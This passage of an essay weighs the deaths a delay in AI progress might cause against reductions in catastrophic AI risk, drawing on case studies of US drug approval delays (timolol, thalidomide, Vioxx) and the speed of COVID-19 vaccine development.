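The shares are guesses, but cause-of-death figures help show what each would require. Heart diseases accounted for 32 per cent of deaths in 2023 and cancers for 18 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. If AI prevented no other deaths, it would have to prevent three in five of these to reach a share of 30 per cent, or one in ten to reach 5 per cent.

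### The tolls that people quote

Published tolls are mostly close to the top row. Barnett's is 68 million a year, higher than the current number of deaths because he allows for an ageing population. The Planned Obsolescence essay starts from about 150,000 deaths a day, or 55 million a year. Alex Plesa, who works on ageing and doesn't discuss AI pauses, writes in *When aging becomes optional* that age-related causes kill over 100,000 people a day and 36 million a year. The toll of a year's delay would be 36 million if AI ended all those deaths. Amodei wrote on X in August 2026 that it would be possible to cure most human disease in roughly five to ten years. If "most" means at least half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to at least 31 million deaths.

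None of these figures includes a reduction for pass-through, and that omission can change the conclusion. After reading Yudkowsky and Soares, one forum writer calculated whether to support a ten-year pause. The writer assumed 60 million deaths a year, a world population of 8 billion, AGI in 40 years without a pause, and a catastrophe probability that the pause would cut from 10 to 5 per cent. Without the pause, 2.4 billion people die before AGI arrives, and the catastrophe adds 800 million expected deaths. With the pause, 3 billion die before AGI, and the catastrophe adds 400 million. The pause therefore leads to 200 million more expected deaths, and the writer decided against it.

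The calculation assumes that people stop dying on the day AGI arrives, though the writer never stated this. If AI medicine would prevent 30 per cent of deaths, and the writer's estimates of the danger stay the same, the ten extra years lose 180 million lives instead of 600 million. The pause still saves 400 million, a net gain of 220 million lives.

### Why all the deaths in a year is too many

Counting every death in a year as the toll of a year's delay assumes that AI medicine would save everyone, that it is certain to come, and that delaying AI by a year would delay treatments reaching patients by a full year. Drugs could not prevent some deaths, such as those from accidents (about 4 per cent of all deaths) and suicide (1.3 per cent). Many of the others who die are in their nineties and would soon have died of something else. So for a year with as many deaths as 2024, 62 million is an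 upper bound on the toll of a year's delay.

Annual deaths will rise, though, and Statistics Times cites a UN projection of 122.9 million in 2100. If AI medicine matured only at the end of the century, the toll at a 30 per cent share would be about 37 million for each year of delay, twice the figure in the table. Most of those people are not alive now, so they hardly count on a strict person-affecting view.

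### Deaths and years of life

Preventing a death only postpones it, and the length of the postponement matters. Suppose one delay takes 70 years of life from each of 1.6 million small children, and another takes six years from each of 9.3 million people in their eighties. The second delay causes almost six times as many deaths but loses about half as many years of life, 56 million against about 110 million. Counting only deaths therefore overstates the harm of a delay if AI would mostly help the very old live a little longer, and understates it if AI would help the young, or would reverse ageing and give old people another century.

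Whether Barnett's ten-year pause came out well or badly depended on how many years AI medicine added to a life, and the same is true of a one-year delay. In the row with a 30 per cent share and full pass-through, the delay loses 186 million life-years if each patient gains ten years from AI. Using Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years for an average person, a catastrophe would lose about 350 billion, including the years AI would have added later. The delay therefore loses as many life-years as a 0.05 per cent chance of catastrophe would on average. If each patient gains 200 years, the equivalent probability is about 0.45 per cent.

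### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Five million children under five die each year, according to Our World in Data's figures for 2019. Infectious diseases kill about 2.2 million of them, and preterm birth and other disorders around birth kill 1.9 million. Vaccines, basic medicines, rehydration, better nutrition and care for newborns could prevent a large share of these deaths. Diarrhoea, malaria and respiratory infections alone kill about 4,300 young children a day, or 1.6 million a year. That equals the number of deaths attributed to a year's delay in AI in the lowest row of the table.

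Infant mortality also varies widely by region. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for demographic studies, gives a rate of 41.9 per thousand births in Africa, 3.2 in Europe and 25.9 worldwide. If every region had Europe's rate, about three million fewer babies would die each year, and this would require no new discoveries.

These children lack money, clinics, staff and supplies. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence essay asked why the companies that own advanced AI would care for the poor and sick, when cures already exist that don't reach them. Andreessen would answer that technology makes things cheaper and that growth pays for care. That is a reasonable hope, since countries generally get healthier as they get richer. AI might also make diagnosis cheap in places with few doctors. But these gains reach a child in a poor country through incomes, governments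 and health systems, so delaying AI capability by a year may delay them by much less than a year, or have no clear effect. The case that AI is what's missing is much stronger for cancers and dementias that no doctor can cure.

Hospitals in rich countries also fail to use what they have. The Townhall columnist reports that a quarter of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, were harmed in a single month, and that reviewers judged 43 per cent of the harm preventable. AI tools, some of them already on sale, might catch some of these errors.

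If keeping a life-saving technology from existing is a form of murder, as Andreessen claims, it is hard to see why not paying for someone's life-saving vaccine is so much better. One forum writer, using an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell, reckoned that an extra $300 million in donations would save about 30,000 lives. At that rate of $10,000 a life, saving 1.6 million people a year would cost about $16 billion, although the cost per life would rise as charities used up the cheapest opportunities. Andreessen could reply that blocking a technology is worse than not giving money, and most people would agree, but few would call either one murder.

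### The catastrophe probability that equals a year's delay

Dividing the death toll of a one-year delay in AI by the 8.2 billion people alive gives the chance of everyone dying that would kill as many people, on average, as the delay. If the delay lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than this, it saves more people than die because of it.

| Assumption | Deaths from a one-year delay | Equivalent chance of everyone's death |
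|---|---|---|
| Barnett | 68 million | 0.83% |
| Every death in 2024 | 62 million | 0.76% |
| Forum calculation | 60 million | 0.73% |
| Planned Obsolescence | 55 million | 0.67% |
| Plesa's age-related deaths | 36 million | 0.44% |
| 30% preventable, full pass-through | 18.6 million | 0.23% |
| 30% preventable, half pass-through | 9.3 million | 0.11% |
| 5% preventable, half pass-through | 1.6 million | 0.02% |

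On the highest published toll, removing less than one percentage point of risk would be enough to offset the deaths from a year's delay. If AI could prevent 30 per cent of deaths, the delay would need to remove about one chance in 440. A delay might not meet even these low thresholds, because a pause that moved AI development to a less careful country could raise the risk as well as causing the deaths from the delay.

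In one online exchange, both people accepted that a one-year pause would have to improve the odds of a good outcome by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. One thought that a pause right around the arrival of AGI would improve them by at least ten points, which would make it worthwhile even for someone with an elderly relative dying of cancer. The other put the total risk at not much more than 10 per cent, which left little room for such a large improvement. This person found it plausible that a pause could improve the odds by more than 0.7 points, but doubted the explanations people had given of how it would make AI safer.

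*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during a takeoff, a period in which AI improves very fast. It measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk at each moment. In its benchmark case, a month's pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117. If the hazard is everyone's death, that multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.12, so a 50 per cent chance becomes 56 per cent. If AI could prevent 30 per cent of deaths, a month's delay would lose 1.6 million lives, or 0.02 per cent of the world's population. A pause early in the takeoff would therefore save, in expectation, several hundred times as many lives as it lost.

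But the gain shrinks as the takeoff goes on, and a pause that begins after about 16 months makes things worse, because the existing model is dangerous by then and people remain exposed to it during the pause. Moving computing power into safety research more than doubles the gain from an early pause, from 0.117 to 0.255, but extends the period in which starting a pause helps by less than a month. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety researchers learn, which nobody has measured.

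In the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare accepts a one-off extinction risk from transformative AI only if the total risk is below 0.28 per cent. Even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of all consumption every year to avoid the risk. The 0.28 per cent limit is close to the 0.23 per cent in the table only by coincidence, because the table's figure is the reduction in risk that makes a year's wait worthwhile.

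A delay would postpone a catastrophe even if it made AI no safer, and the table leaves out the value of that. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, waiting a year gives 8.2 billion people an average of a tenth of a year more life each, or 820 million life-years. If 30 per cent of deaths are preventable and pass-through is full, the wait also leads to about 17 million deaths, after allowing for the 10 per cent chance that the medicine never comes. Waiting therefore saves more life-years than it loses unless those patients would have gained more than about 49 years each. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the limit drops to about four and a half years, which many plausible treatments would exceed.

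Another forum commenter objected to using a threshold like this as a rule. If humanity accepts a 1 per cent risk of extinction to gain a year, and does so every year, its chance of extinction within a century is 63 per cent. With the 0.76 per cent in the table, the chance is still 53 per cent. Bringing forward the launch of one system is a single gamble, so the objection applies only if people keep taking such gambles with each new system or technology, which they may well do. Someone who counts only people now alive has less reason to worry about this cumulative risk, because almost all of them will be dead in a hundred years unless ageing is cured.

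These figures assume a delay of exactly one year, but a one-year pause might delay AI by much longer. The forum writer wolajacy argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (2026) that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. If the delay grew to ten years and 30 per cent of deaths were preventable, the toll would be 186 million lives, and the pause would have to lower the risk by 2.3 percentage points to offset those deaths. Katja Grace, a researcher who wants the public to hear more about the dangers of AI, disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the risk of never restarting is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Her argument is stronger against a permanent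 halt than against a ten-year delay, since investors could stay away for years without forgetting AI's value.

Andreessen's hopes for the future also count against his argument. He wants the world's population to grow to 50 billion or more and then spread to other planets, so he values people who don't exist yet. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a year's delay would prevent very few. If the 50 billion count alongside the 8.2 billion people alive now, the extinction risk with an expected loss of 18.6 million lives falls from 0.23 to 0.03 per cent.

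## Late approval of beta-blockers in the United States

American doctors and economists have had much the same argument about past deaths that Andreessen's supporters and critics are having about future ones. In the 1960s and 1970s the FDA approved many new drugs later than British regulators did, and critics estimated how many people had died waiting for one of them, timolol. Timolol is a beta-blocker, one of a class of drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure.

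### The law that followed thalidomide

From 1938, American companies had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had 180 days to refuse it. Around 1960, women in West Germany and other countries took the tranquilliser thalidomide during pregnancy, and about 10,000 gave birth to babies with severely deformed limbs or other defects. The FDA was still delaying approval when the news broke, so the drug never went on sale in the United States. But some American doctors had received it for experiments, and public alarm helped Congress pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962.

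*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, describes what changed. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the 180-day limit no longer applied. The FDA also gained control over how companies tested drugs on people, and could stop a trial or order changes to it.

The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market without any of these powers. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, the drug researchers Wardell and Lasagna argue that the new requirements wouldn't have prevented a similar disaster. So the harm that Americans avoided in 1961 supports checking safety before a drug goes on sale, but not the slower system that followed.

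### Fewer new drugs, and later ones

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the 1962 amendments, Peltzman fitted a formula to data from the years before them. The formula predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already available. For the later years, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

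Patients lose nothing if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been selling poor drugs with exaggerated claims, demand for a typical new drug would have fallen as doctors found out. He compared how demand changed over time for drugs introduced before and after the law, and concluded that patients had lost far more by missing out on effective drugs than they had saved by avoiding ineffective ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all drug purchases. He measured the loss in money rather than lives, and left drug safety to a longer study.

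Other economists disputed Peltzman's method. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, even Gieringer (1985), who wanted to abolish mandatory approval and let patients choose for themselves, thought Peltzman had blamed the law for too much of the decline in new drugs. The decline began some months before the law took effect and also happened abroad, and companies may have voluntarily become more careful after thalidomide. Peltzman's best evidence against this is that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

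Critics called the gap between the two countries the "drug lag". Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. By 1979 the FDA was taking 34 months to approve a drug application, according to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*. Many American doctors didn't know about the drugs they lacked. When Wardell and Lasagna asked doctors in Rochester, New York, about twelve drugs, the average respondent had heard of 1.6 of them.

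The FDA approved its first beta-blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain, and critics complained that it allowed only a few uses, against the advice of heart specialists. The FDA was cautious because it suspected a safety risk, and according to the economics website Econlib, it ordered long-term animal studies to investigate. Critics replied that beta-blockers could save at least 10,000 lives a year, an estimate Wardell had made for practolol, a beta-blocker sold in Britain but not in the United States.

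### How many people died waiting for timolol

British doctors could prescribe timolol from June 1974. In 1981 researchers published a trial in which it reduced deaths among heart attack survivors, and seven months later, in November, the FDA approved it for that use. The FDA estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. The Wall Street Journal, which reported the estimate, also published an editorial headlined "100,000 Killed" in November.

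Gieringer multiplied the FDA's estimate by the length of the delay. For the seven months between the trial and the approval, this gives about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But Wardell had pointed to clinical evidence from as early as 1974 that beta-blockers prevented second heart attacks. Counting from then, the delay lasted seven years and led to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

A man who died of a second heart attack in 1980, when timolol would have saved him, lost the drug's benefit for good, but the delay did not harm a man who had his first heart attack in 1983. On behalf of people like the first man, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died yesterday if a drug approved today will start saving lives tomorrow.

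The answer depends mostly on when the delay began, and on how many patients would have taken the drug:

| When the delay began | Every suitable patient treated | Half of them treated |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the 1981 trial | 4,000 to 5,800 deaths | 2,000 to 2,900 deaths |
| The first evidence, in 1974 | 45,000 to 70,000 deaths | 23,000 to 35,000 deaths |

The larger figures assume that doctors would have acted on the 1974 evidence. American doctors were already free to prescribe propranolol for heart-attack patients, since the law let them use an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. Gieringer concedes this in a footnote but says that doctors were usually reluctant. If that was because the evidence was weak, earlier approval of timolol might not have changed much until somebody ran a large trial. The larger figures are closer to the truth if doctors held back because the FDA hadn't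 endorsed the use.

Doctors were also slow to use beta-blockers after the FDA had approved them. In 2000, nineteen years after the approval, researchers at the University of California San Francisco calculated that prescribing the drugs to more heart-attack patients could still save thousands of lives (*Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives*, 2000). Treating every suitable patient from the first day was never realistic, so the right-hand column of the table is more believable.

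Slashdot's *Beta Blockers for Heart Attack Survivors* cites a 2025 CNN report on new research, which found that beta-blockers don't benefit most people who have had a heart attack and may harm some women. This doesn't show that the 1981 trial was wrong, because doctors now treat heart attacks quickly and with other drugs that didn't exist then. But it does mean that the drug was most valuable while Americans were waiting for it, so giving it to patients in 2025 couldn't make up for what patients lost in 1978.

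Gieringer also estimated how many deaths would result from delaying all new drugs. He took the fall in American death rates from diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia between 1950 and 1977, and asked medical experts how much of it was due to drugs. From their answers he calculated that approval delays of 8 to 19 months would lead to 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. He calls the inputs "best guess" estimates. Most of the gains came from drugs that the FDA had approved before 1962, when delays were short, so the range is a hypothetical toll from delay, not an estimate of the deaths the 1962 law caused.

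### The cost of approving too early

If the FDA had approved thalidomide, the drug might have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 American children. The lower figure is based on the worldwide rate, and the higher one, Peltzman's worst case, on the rate in West Germany.

That is well below 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, but the victims were babies. Suppose timolol would have given each patient five more years, and thalidomide would have taken away a third of the value of each child's 70 years. On those invented assumptions, seven years without timolol lost 225,000 to 350,000 years of life, and approving thalidomide would have lost the equivalent of 230,000 to 440,000. The two mistakes are then about the same size.

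Practolol, the drug behind Wardell's estimate of 10,000 lives saved a year, turned out to be harmful. Gieringer's list of drug disasters includes 1,000 casualties from it in Britain between 1969 and 1975, and doctors discovered its side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use. The United States had about four times Britain's population, so faster approval there might have harmed about 4,000 people. If Wardell's estimate was right, faster approval would still have saved many more.

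Doctors have also caused harm by adopting a use of beta-blockers too readily. Hawkes (2013) reports in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* that researchers at Imperial College London blamed up to 10,000 British deaths on a guideline that recommended the drugs during surgery other than heart surgery. The guideline relied heavily on a trial led by a researcher whose work had since been discredited.

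Wardell and Lasagna compared harms and benefits across all the new drugs in Britain and the United States. They found that Britain had suffered a little more from toxic drugs and had gained much more from effective ones. On balance they thought the United States had "lost more than it has gained". But they blamed the way officials applied the 1962 law rather than the law itself, which they credited with raising the standard of drug research.

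Economists got a cleaner test when the United States sped up its approvals. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA fees and the FDA promises faster decisions. The FDA (1997) announced that the median approval took 15.4 months by 1996. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the loss from drugs approved in those years and later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 life-years. They meant this as an extreme upper limit, since they attributed every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

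The painkiller Vioxx alone may have been enough to reverse that result. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after researchers found that it caused heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted victims from reports that patients, doctors and companies had sent to the FDA, but most people never report such harm. Epidemiologists who compared Californians taking Vioxx with others taking similar painkillers estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide, 44 per cent of them fatal. If each person who died lost about 16 years of life, as Philipson's team assumed, the deaths add up to a loss of between 600,000 and a million life-years, at least twice what the faster approvals had gained.

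An FDA official dismissed the Vioxx estimate as a mathematical model built on assumptions, and nobody can show that a slower review would have caught the problem. But if the estimate is even half right, one bad approval can cancel most or all of the gains from years of good ones. Averages over many drugs don't reflect this risk until such an approval happens.

### Mistakes that regulators can correct

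After Congress held hearings on the drug lag in 1979, the FDA created a fast track for important drugs, and their approval times fell by as much as 40 per cent. One of the first drugs approved this way was Oraflex, an arthritis drug that killed 11 Americans and came off the market in 1982.

Regulators notice the harm from approving a bad drug more easily than the harm from delaying a good one. Parents of children harmed by thalidomide could point to the drug, but the widow of a man who died of a second heart attack in 1978 had no reason to blame the FDA. Wardell and Lasagna noted that countries had systems for counting the harm drugs do, but nobody had a comparable method for counting the good, and they thought this biased decisions towards caution. Congress also pushed the FDA towards caution. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner, said it had held more hearings to criticise approvals than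 his staff could count.

Timolol's approval came too late for patients who had already died, as did the withdrawal of Vioxx for people the drug had already harmed. But neither the delay with timolol nor the haste with Vioxx stopped later patients from benefiting from the correction, or researchers from working out what had gone wrong.

Many uses of AI resemble drugs in this respect. If a program that reads scans misses tumours, hospitals can stop using it and look for the affected patients. The lesson of timolol applies directly to such tools and mostly favours faster approval with careful monitoring afterwards.

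The comparison with beta-blockers fails for an AI that could kill everyone, because nobody could withdraw it afterwards. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, more than Gieringer's highest estimate of deaths from the seven-month delay of timolol. A long delay to general AI could hold back hundreds of drugs rather than one, so the possible harm from delay is also larger, but only extinction would make it impossible to find out who was right.

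American regulators also had other countries to learn from. Gieringer reports that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal thalidomide's effects, and he thinks the FDA might well have approved the drug if birth defects in Europe hadn't revealed the danger first. Americans were protected partly by what regulators learned from the harm to Europeans. That supports Barnett's view that people make technologies safe by using them, but it also shows that early users can be harmed in the process. If an AI system killed everyone, no country would be left to learn from it.

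The drug comparison therefore holds only to the extent that dangerous AI would first fail in smaller ways that people could survive, and that people would react in time. They have a mixed record of doing so with drugs. In the 1960s, about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere died from asthma inhalers that delivered too strong a dose of the drug isoproterenol. Doctors had linked deaths to the drug by 1964, but health authorities didn't issue a public warning until three years later.

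## COVID-19 vaccines, from design to delivered doses

In 1979 the FDA took nearly three years to approve a typical drug application. In 2020 companies designed, tested and won authorisation for two COVID-19 vaccines in about a year. People who expect AI to speed up medicine mostly expect it to speed up discovery, so it matters how much of that year was spent on discovery.

### Two days of design

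Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. By 13 January the biotechnology company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a final vaccine design, according to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020). Their vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA) molecules that instruct the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein, which the immune system learns to recognise. Scientists can design such a vaccine on a computer from the genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus.

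The two days followed years of preparation. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that Moderna had already agreed to start a dry run as soon as somebody posted the sequence, so that it and the NIH could learn how fast they could respond to a new virus. Researchers had also solved a problem with the spike protein, which changes shape when the virus enters a cell. A vaccine works better if the protein stays in its earlier shape, and the review *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* explains that researchers had worked out how to hold it there while studying MERS, a related coronavirus.

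Moderna needed another 322 days to make the vaccine, test it and apply for emergency authorisation:

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making, checking and shipping the first batch | 13 January to 24 February | 42 |
| Preparing the first human trial | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Final trial, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |

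The early trials tested safety, dose and immune response in a few hundred volunteers. The final trial, phase 3, had to show that the vaccine prevented disease. According to *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*, the plan was to assign 30,000 adults at random to receive either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group fell ill. The FDA authorised the vaccine in December.

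### Steps that ran side by side

Drug companies usually finish one phase of testing before they pay for the next, and wait for good results before they pay for a factory, because many candidates fail. In 2020, COVID-19 vaccine developers ran these steps in parallel. Some trial phases overlapped with each other and with animal studies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit of the US vaccine programme. Moderna signed a deal with the manufacturer Lonza on 1 May, aiming for up to a billion doses a year. That was four weeks before Moderna's phase 2 trial began and almost three months before phase 3.

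Governments made this affordable by taking on much of the risk. Two weeks before the Lonza deal, the US government had awarded Moderna up to $483 million, according to Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020). Governments also signed advance purchase agreements, promising to buy doses before anyone knew whether a vaccine worked. They risked losing money on unusable doses so that people could get a working vaccine months sooner. According to GAO, the US programme also backed several types of vaccine, so one failure would not have left it with nothing.

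The epidemic also shortened the trials. If a trial needs 150 cases of illness to give a clear answer and one in 300 of its 15,000 placebo recipients falls ill each month, it takes about three months. If infection is half as common, it takes six. According to *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines*, scientists worried in 2020 that countries might suppress the virus too well for trials to finish, and organisers were moving trials to places with more infections. Trials of drugs for slow diseases such as dementia don't get this speedup from an epidemic.

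### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

Any estimate of the deaths that vaccines prevented depends on a model, because nobody can observe the pandemic without vaccines. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled the spread of the virus in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. For each country, they used deaths to estimate how fast the virus was spreading at each date. Then they ran the model again with the same rates of spread but no vaccines, and counted the extra deaths.

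"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" estimates that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020, the date of the first dose outside a trial, and 8 December 2021. That estimate is based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths, which many countries undercounted. The estimate based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, is 19.8 million.

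The weak point is the assumption that the virus would have spread just as fast without vaccines. Many governments lifted restrictions because people had been vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept some restrictions or brought them back, and frightened people would have stayed at home. Watson and colleagues did not adjust for this because they thought these reactions were too hard to predict. Some of the deaths their method counts as prevented by vaccines would therefore have been avoided anyway, though people would have suffered longer lockdowns.

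EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination* (2025) reports a far lower estimate, from a 2025 study led by the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis. His team estimated that vaccines had prevented 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Nine in ten of those saved were 60 or older. The team combined estimates of how often infection kills, how well vaccination protects against death, and how many people caught the virus before or after their doses. It also estimated that vaccines had saved 14.8 million life-years, or about six years for each death prevented.

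The gap is wider than these totals suggest, because the Ioannidis estimate covers almost four years, up to October 2024 (HealthDay, 2025). Of the lives saved, 57 per cent were saved during the Omicron period, which began around the end of 2021, according to Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that republished a medical news report. That leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the first year of vaccination, for which Watson and colleagues estimated 14.4 to 19.8 million. Ioannidis told reporters that the earlier work had overestimated how well vaccines worked, did not account enough for how quickly protection faded, and relied on worse estimates of how deadly the virus was.

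Other researchers' results suggest that Ioannidis's number is too low and Watson's too high. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccination prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before mid-November 2021. Economists at the University of Southern California and Brown University compared vaccination with actual excess deaths in 43 countries, then extended the result to 141. Their working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, estimated that vaccination prevented 2.4 million deaths from January to August 2021, according to CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*. That is over twice what Ioannidis's figures imply for the whole first year, but a small fraction of Watson's estimate.

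### What one month was worth

Dividing each total by the months it covers gives a rough value for a month of vaccination:

| Estimate | Deaths prevented | Months | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, excess deaths | 19.8 million | 12 | 1.65 million |
| Watson, reported deaths | 14.4 million | 12 | 1.2 million |
| USC and Brown | 2.4 million | 8 | 300,000 |
| Ioannidis, before Omicron | 1.1 million | 12 | 90,000 |
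| Ioannidis, whole period | 2.5 million | 46 | 55,000 |

The uncertainty each team reported gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.7 million a month for Watson. For Ioannidis, the range is about 50,000 to 140,000 a month if the pre-Omicron share stays the same.

An average month only approximates the value of an earlier start, since an extra month matters most just before a wave of infections. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) simulated an earlier start directly by moving the whole campaign forward 232 days, to 20 April 2020, a hundred days after the genome became public. In the simulation, this prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or about 1.1 million per month gained. If governments used the earlier vaccines to lift restrictions sooner, the gain fell to 5.76 million, about 760,000 per month, but countries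 had an average of 70 fewer days of restrictions.

These results come from an extended version of Watson's model, so they don't independently support it. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which promotes the hundred-day goal, funded the study, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. Even at the bottom of the range, a one-month delay led to about 50,000 deaths, as many as the higher estimates for timolol's seven-year delay. People who died of the virus in November 2020 missed out on a vaccine that Moderna had designed ten months earlier.

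### Infecting volunteers on purpose

Researchers testing the vaccines waited many months for volunteers to catch the virus by chance. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate a small group, give others a placebo, and deliberately infect everyone. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (March 2020), Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing phase 3 with such trials, which they thought might shorten the process by many months. They accepted that volunteers could become severely ill or die, but argued that the benefits of an earlier vaccine could outweigh this risk.

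Comparing expected deaths makes a strong case for challenge trials. If 200 volunteers each ran a one in 1,000 risk of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 0.2, while on Ioannidis's lowest monthly figure more than 1,600 people were dying for each day of delay. Critics mostly objected on other grounds. Doctors can cure volunteers in typhoid challenge trials with antibiotics, but in 2020 they had no reliable treatment for COVID-19, and nobody could accurately tell volunteers what they were agreeing to. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, pointed out that the benefit to society, which is supposed to justify the risk, depends on companies making the vaccine and governments distributing it. A trial on a couple of hundred healthy young people would also provide little evidence about protection in old people, who were most likely to die, and would almost certainly miss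 a side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000.

If a challenge trial had given an answer in two months instead of the four that phase 3 took, the time gained would have saved 1.5 to 2.2 million lives on Barnsley's figures, or 100,000 to 290,000 on Ioannidis's. But companies had few doses at the end of 2020, and Watson and colleagues expected vaccination to have had little effect in the first months of 2021, while countries were still building up their campaigns. Quicker approval without more doses would therefore have saved fewer people than these figures suggest.

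Human challenge trials saved no time. *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* records that the British government commissioned a group to prepare one in early 2020. In October, more than a hundred scientists and other professionals, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter calling for such trials, according to *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*. Imperial College London began its study in March 2021, when millions of people had already received vaccine doses. A method that takes a year to set up can save time in an emergency only if it is set up beforehand.

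### Who got the doses

By 8 December 2021, a year after the first dose, 55.9 per cent of the world's people had received at least one. Watson and colleagues estimated that 69 per cent of people were fully vaccinated in high-income countries, 50 per cent in upper-middle-income ones, 30 per cent in lower-middle-income ones and under 4 per cent in low-income ones. For most people in the poorest countries, delivery had already taken longer than design, testing and approval together.

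COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20 per cent of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and WHO aimed for 40 per cent of people in every country. Both missed their targets, partly because richer countries obtained a larger share of the supply and companies didn't meet their contracts. Some doses arrived shortly before they expired, and some people refused them.

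Watson and colleagues estimated that meeting the COVAX target would have prevented another 156,900 deaths, and that meeting the WHO target would have prevented another 599,300. The economists from USC and Brown estimated that sharing doses in proportion to population would have saved about 670,000 more lives by August 2021. They also found that this would have lowered the economic value of the lives saved by $1.8 trillion, because the standard method values a life by what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. That method puts a life in Switzerland at $9.4 million and one in Afghanistan at $60,000. Anyone who adds up the cost of slowing AI in money rather than lives would weight people the same way.

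In Watson's and Barnsley's models, meeting WHO's target would have saved about as many lives worldwide as starting vaccination everywhere two to four weeks earlier. In low-income countries, meeting the target would have prevented 200,000 deaths and starting 232 days earlier would have prevented 260,000, so fairer delivery would have saved about as many lives there as starting almost six months earlier.

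### How much a faster designer could have saved

If an AI had designed Moderna's vaccine the instant the sequence appeared, it would have saved two of the 324 days, or under 1 per cent of the time. On the estimates above, that would have saved between 3,000 and 110,000 lives. Shortening testing by a month would have saved about 15 times as many, if doses had been ready to use. Starting the factories a month earlier would have had about the same effect, if supply was what limited vaccination.

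Slower design would have delayed the vaccines far more than faster design could have sped them up. No trial could begin until there was a vaccine to test, so taking two months to design one instead of two days would have delayed nearly everything after it by almost two months. A slowdown that took away a design tool people already relied on could therefore be harmful in an emergency, even if a better tool would add almost nothing.

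AI might also shorten the later steps. Barnsley and colleagues list what a hundred-day vaccine would need, including libraries of vaccines prepared in advance, standing clinical trial networks, and blood markers that show early whether someone is protected. AI could speed up the research needed for the libraries and the markers, but that research would have to be done before the outbreak. Somebody would still have to recruit volunteers, wait for their immune systems to respond, and pay for clinics in countries that had too few.

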